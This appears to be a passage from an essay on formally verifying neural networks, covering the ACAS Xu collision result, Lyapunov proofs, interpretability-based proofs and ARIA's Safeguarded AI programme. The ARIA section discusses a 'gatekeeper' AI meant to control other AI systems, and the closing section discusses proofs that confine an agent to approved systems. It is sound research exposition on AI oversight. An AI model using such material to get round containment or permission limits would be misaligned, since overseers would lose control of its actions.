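A network can give reasonable advice in every situation its specification describes and still fail at its purpose. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft move.

Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They made the environment as easy as possible, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice at once, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from a collision to find every cell that could lead to one. When a path to a collision remained, they used smaller cells to check whether it was real or only an effect of the approximation. They found encounters in which the original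 networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

The easy conditions make this result stronger, because better sensors or more predictable behavior from the other aircraft would not have prevented the collisions. The same conditions would have made a proof of safety weaker. Bak and Tran's result applies to networks based on an early prototype, so it doesn't show that the ACAS Xu system itself is unsafe.

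Some proofs do cover a network and its surroundings for an unlimited time. They often rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures the distance from a desired state and shrinks at every step. Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and a network g chooses a correction, so that the next difference is

x′ = x + g(x)

A network verifier first proves that g(x) differs from −0.5x by at most 0.1 × |x| whenever x lies between −10 and 10. Then

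|x′| ≤ 0.5 × |x| + 0.1 × |x| = 0.6 × |x|

The difference between the room's temperature and its target shrinks by at least 40 per cent at every step, so a room that starts within 10 degrees of its target stays within 10 degrees and approaches the target. The verifier had to check the network over one range of inputs, and a line of algebra covers all later steps.

For more complicated systems, a suitable quantity may be too hard to guess, so researchers train a second network to compute one. A verifier then checks that its value decreases throughout the chosen region. This extends verification to a wider environment, but the verifier must now bound two networks. The proof still depends on the world model, here the equation for x′, which doesn't account for an open window.

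### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Other researchers want to prove how often a network is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, trained to output the largest number in a short list. In one version, the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists proves exactly how accurate it is. This requires no understanding of the network, but each additional number in the list makes the proof 64 times as long.

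A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output, so the proof can group lists by a few important values, such as the largest number and the last one, and work out the worst case for each group. Grouping by three values leaves about 262,000 groups. The proof counts a list as an error if the worst-case calculation can't show that the network gets it right, so the result is a lower limit on the real accuracy.

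Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, but among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a better limit. Proof length and the limit together therefore measure how well someone understands a network, and a vague explanation scores badly on that measure.

The method's guarantees weaken as networks become more complex. An explanation typically describes a table of weights as a simple pattern plus a remainder with no visible structure. To stay short, the proof leaves out the remainder's details and uses a worst-case bound on its effect. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 point, and each remainder could reduce the lead by up to 0.3. Three remainders leave a guaranteed lead of 0.1, but a fourth removes the guarantee, even if the remainders nearly cancel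 in practice. A deeper network has more remainders, and later layers can magnify the errors from earlier ones. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and consider it a key challenge for the method.

Later work extended the method to networks with more kinds of component. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers that add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. They found that one layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each neuron acting like one rectangle. This description let them bound the layer's output without running it on every pair of numbers.

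Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking all the pairs, and for 45 per cent of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Two earlier explanations of such networks produced no useful guarantee. Trying to turn them into proofs revealed that they were incomplete, which is a good reason to try such proofs even on very small networks.

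A language model would need far more than a threefold saving. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Checking every text is impossible, so a useful proof would have to be enormously shorter than that check. There would also be no formal property to prove, because nobody has a formula for the correct response to each text, whereas a one-line program can compute the largest number in a list.

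### ARIA changes course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Tegmark and Omohundro's paper as an influence. The programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

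ARIA planned three areas of work. After it published its plan in February 2024, critics warned that the tools might not suit real users. ARIA therefore brought forward its first call for applications, so that the people who would use the tools could influence their design. Larger changes followed in 2025 and 2026:

| Area | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA broadened the work and added the £18 million from machine learning |
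| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities | ARIA cancelled the main stage in late 2025 |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | First-stage projects continue, but ARIA dropped the second stage in favour of cybersecurity |

ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full machine-learning proposals, according to its *Funded projects*. The winner was to work from the beginning of 2026 until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because frontier models had improved faster than he had expected and he thought they would soon have many of the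 necessary abilities anyway.

The same rapid progress led ARIA to change the applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. That goal depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that the pace of progress had proved the hypothesis false. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

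The programme now uses AI to produce verified software and other systems that make society more resilient. This is worthwhile, but success would not show that a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI system. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet. Proving that a firewall blocks forbidden messages is a much narrower task than proving that an AI system can run the grid.

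Ammann still wants to reach physical systems later, with tools that can handle continuous motion, chance and neural networks. AI systems would search for certificates such as Lyapunov functions, and a small checker would verify them. She measures progress by scope (the kinds of system that people can model and verify) and scale (how close the verified product is to real use). Neither directly measures how hard a requirement is to state. A separate part of the programme addresses that problem by studying how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks.

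ARIA's published results in the physical domains are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. ARIA reports that the team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The models could become the basis for a guarantee but don't yet provide one.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA will have a partner organisation attack each verified system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists an application deadline of 31 October 2026 for the autumn round, with decisions due on 30 November.

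One funded project, Keystone, concerns AI directly. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the project aims to produce verified software for running large language models. Such software receives users' questions, distributes them among processors and returns the answers. A fault could take the service down or leak one customer's data to another on the same processor. Keystone began only recently, and it is meant to verify this software, not the model's answers.

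### Larger networks and familiar properties

The results so far are spread very unevenly over the three directions:

| Work | Network | Environment | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 300 neurons | None beyond the range of inputs | Advice suits the situation |
| VNN-COMP image benchmarks | Up to about 138 million parameters | None beyond small changes to an image | Label stays the same |
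| Cohen and colleagues | Large image classifiers | None beyond small changes to an image | Most common label stays the same |
| Bak and Tran | The ACAS Xu networks | Two aircraft in ideal conditions | No collision, which proved false |
| Gross and colleagues | One small transformer at a time | Every list of a fixed length | Output is the largest number, for a proved share of lists |
| Wu and colleagues | One layer of hidden neurons | Every pair of rearrangements | Output is correct, for a proved share of pairs |
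| Keystone (planned) | Not verified | Many users sharing processors | Service works and customers' data stay separate |

One reading of this record is that toy problems helped researchers progress to larger ones. ACAS Xu gave them a shared problem for comparing tools, and bounding and branching now work on networks thousands of times larger. Ordinary software offers a similar precedent. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

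The table also supports the other reading, that researchers kept choosing properties that are easy to state. They can state "the label stays the same" without defining what the image shows, and "the largest number" without judging what people want. Most of the growth in size came with the first property. Bak and Tran checked whether two aircraft could collide, which is also easy to state, but the wider environment alone made the problem much harder, and they found that those networks could allow a collision.

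Verification tools have scaled well with the size of the network, at least for small changes to images. They have made some progress with wider environments, mainly where engineers know the equations of motion. For richer properties, there is no comparable series of results in which success on an easy requirement made a harder one provable. Better bounds don't help with properties that nobody can formally specify.

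Some security properties are easy to state and still worth proving. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its examples include restricting an AI agent to approved systems, isolating sensitive processes, and limiting what data can leave. Engineers can define each of these with a list of permissions, and the proof doesn't have to cover the model's parameters, but it also doesn't cover harm the agent can do within its permissions. The agenda also predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs affordable for infrastructure previously too expensive to verify.
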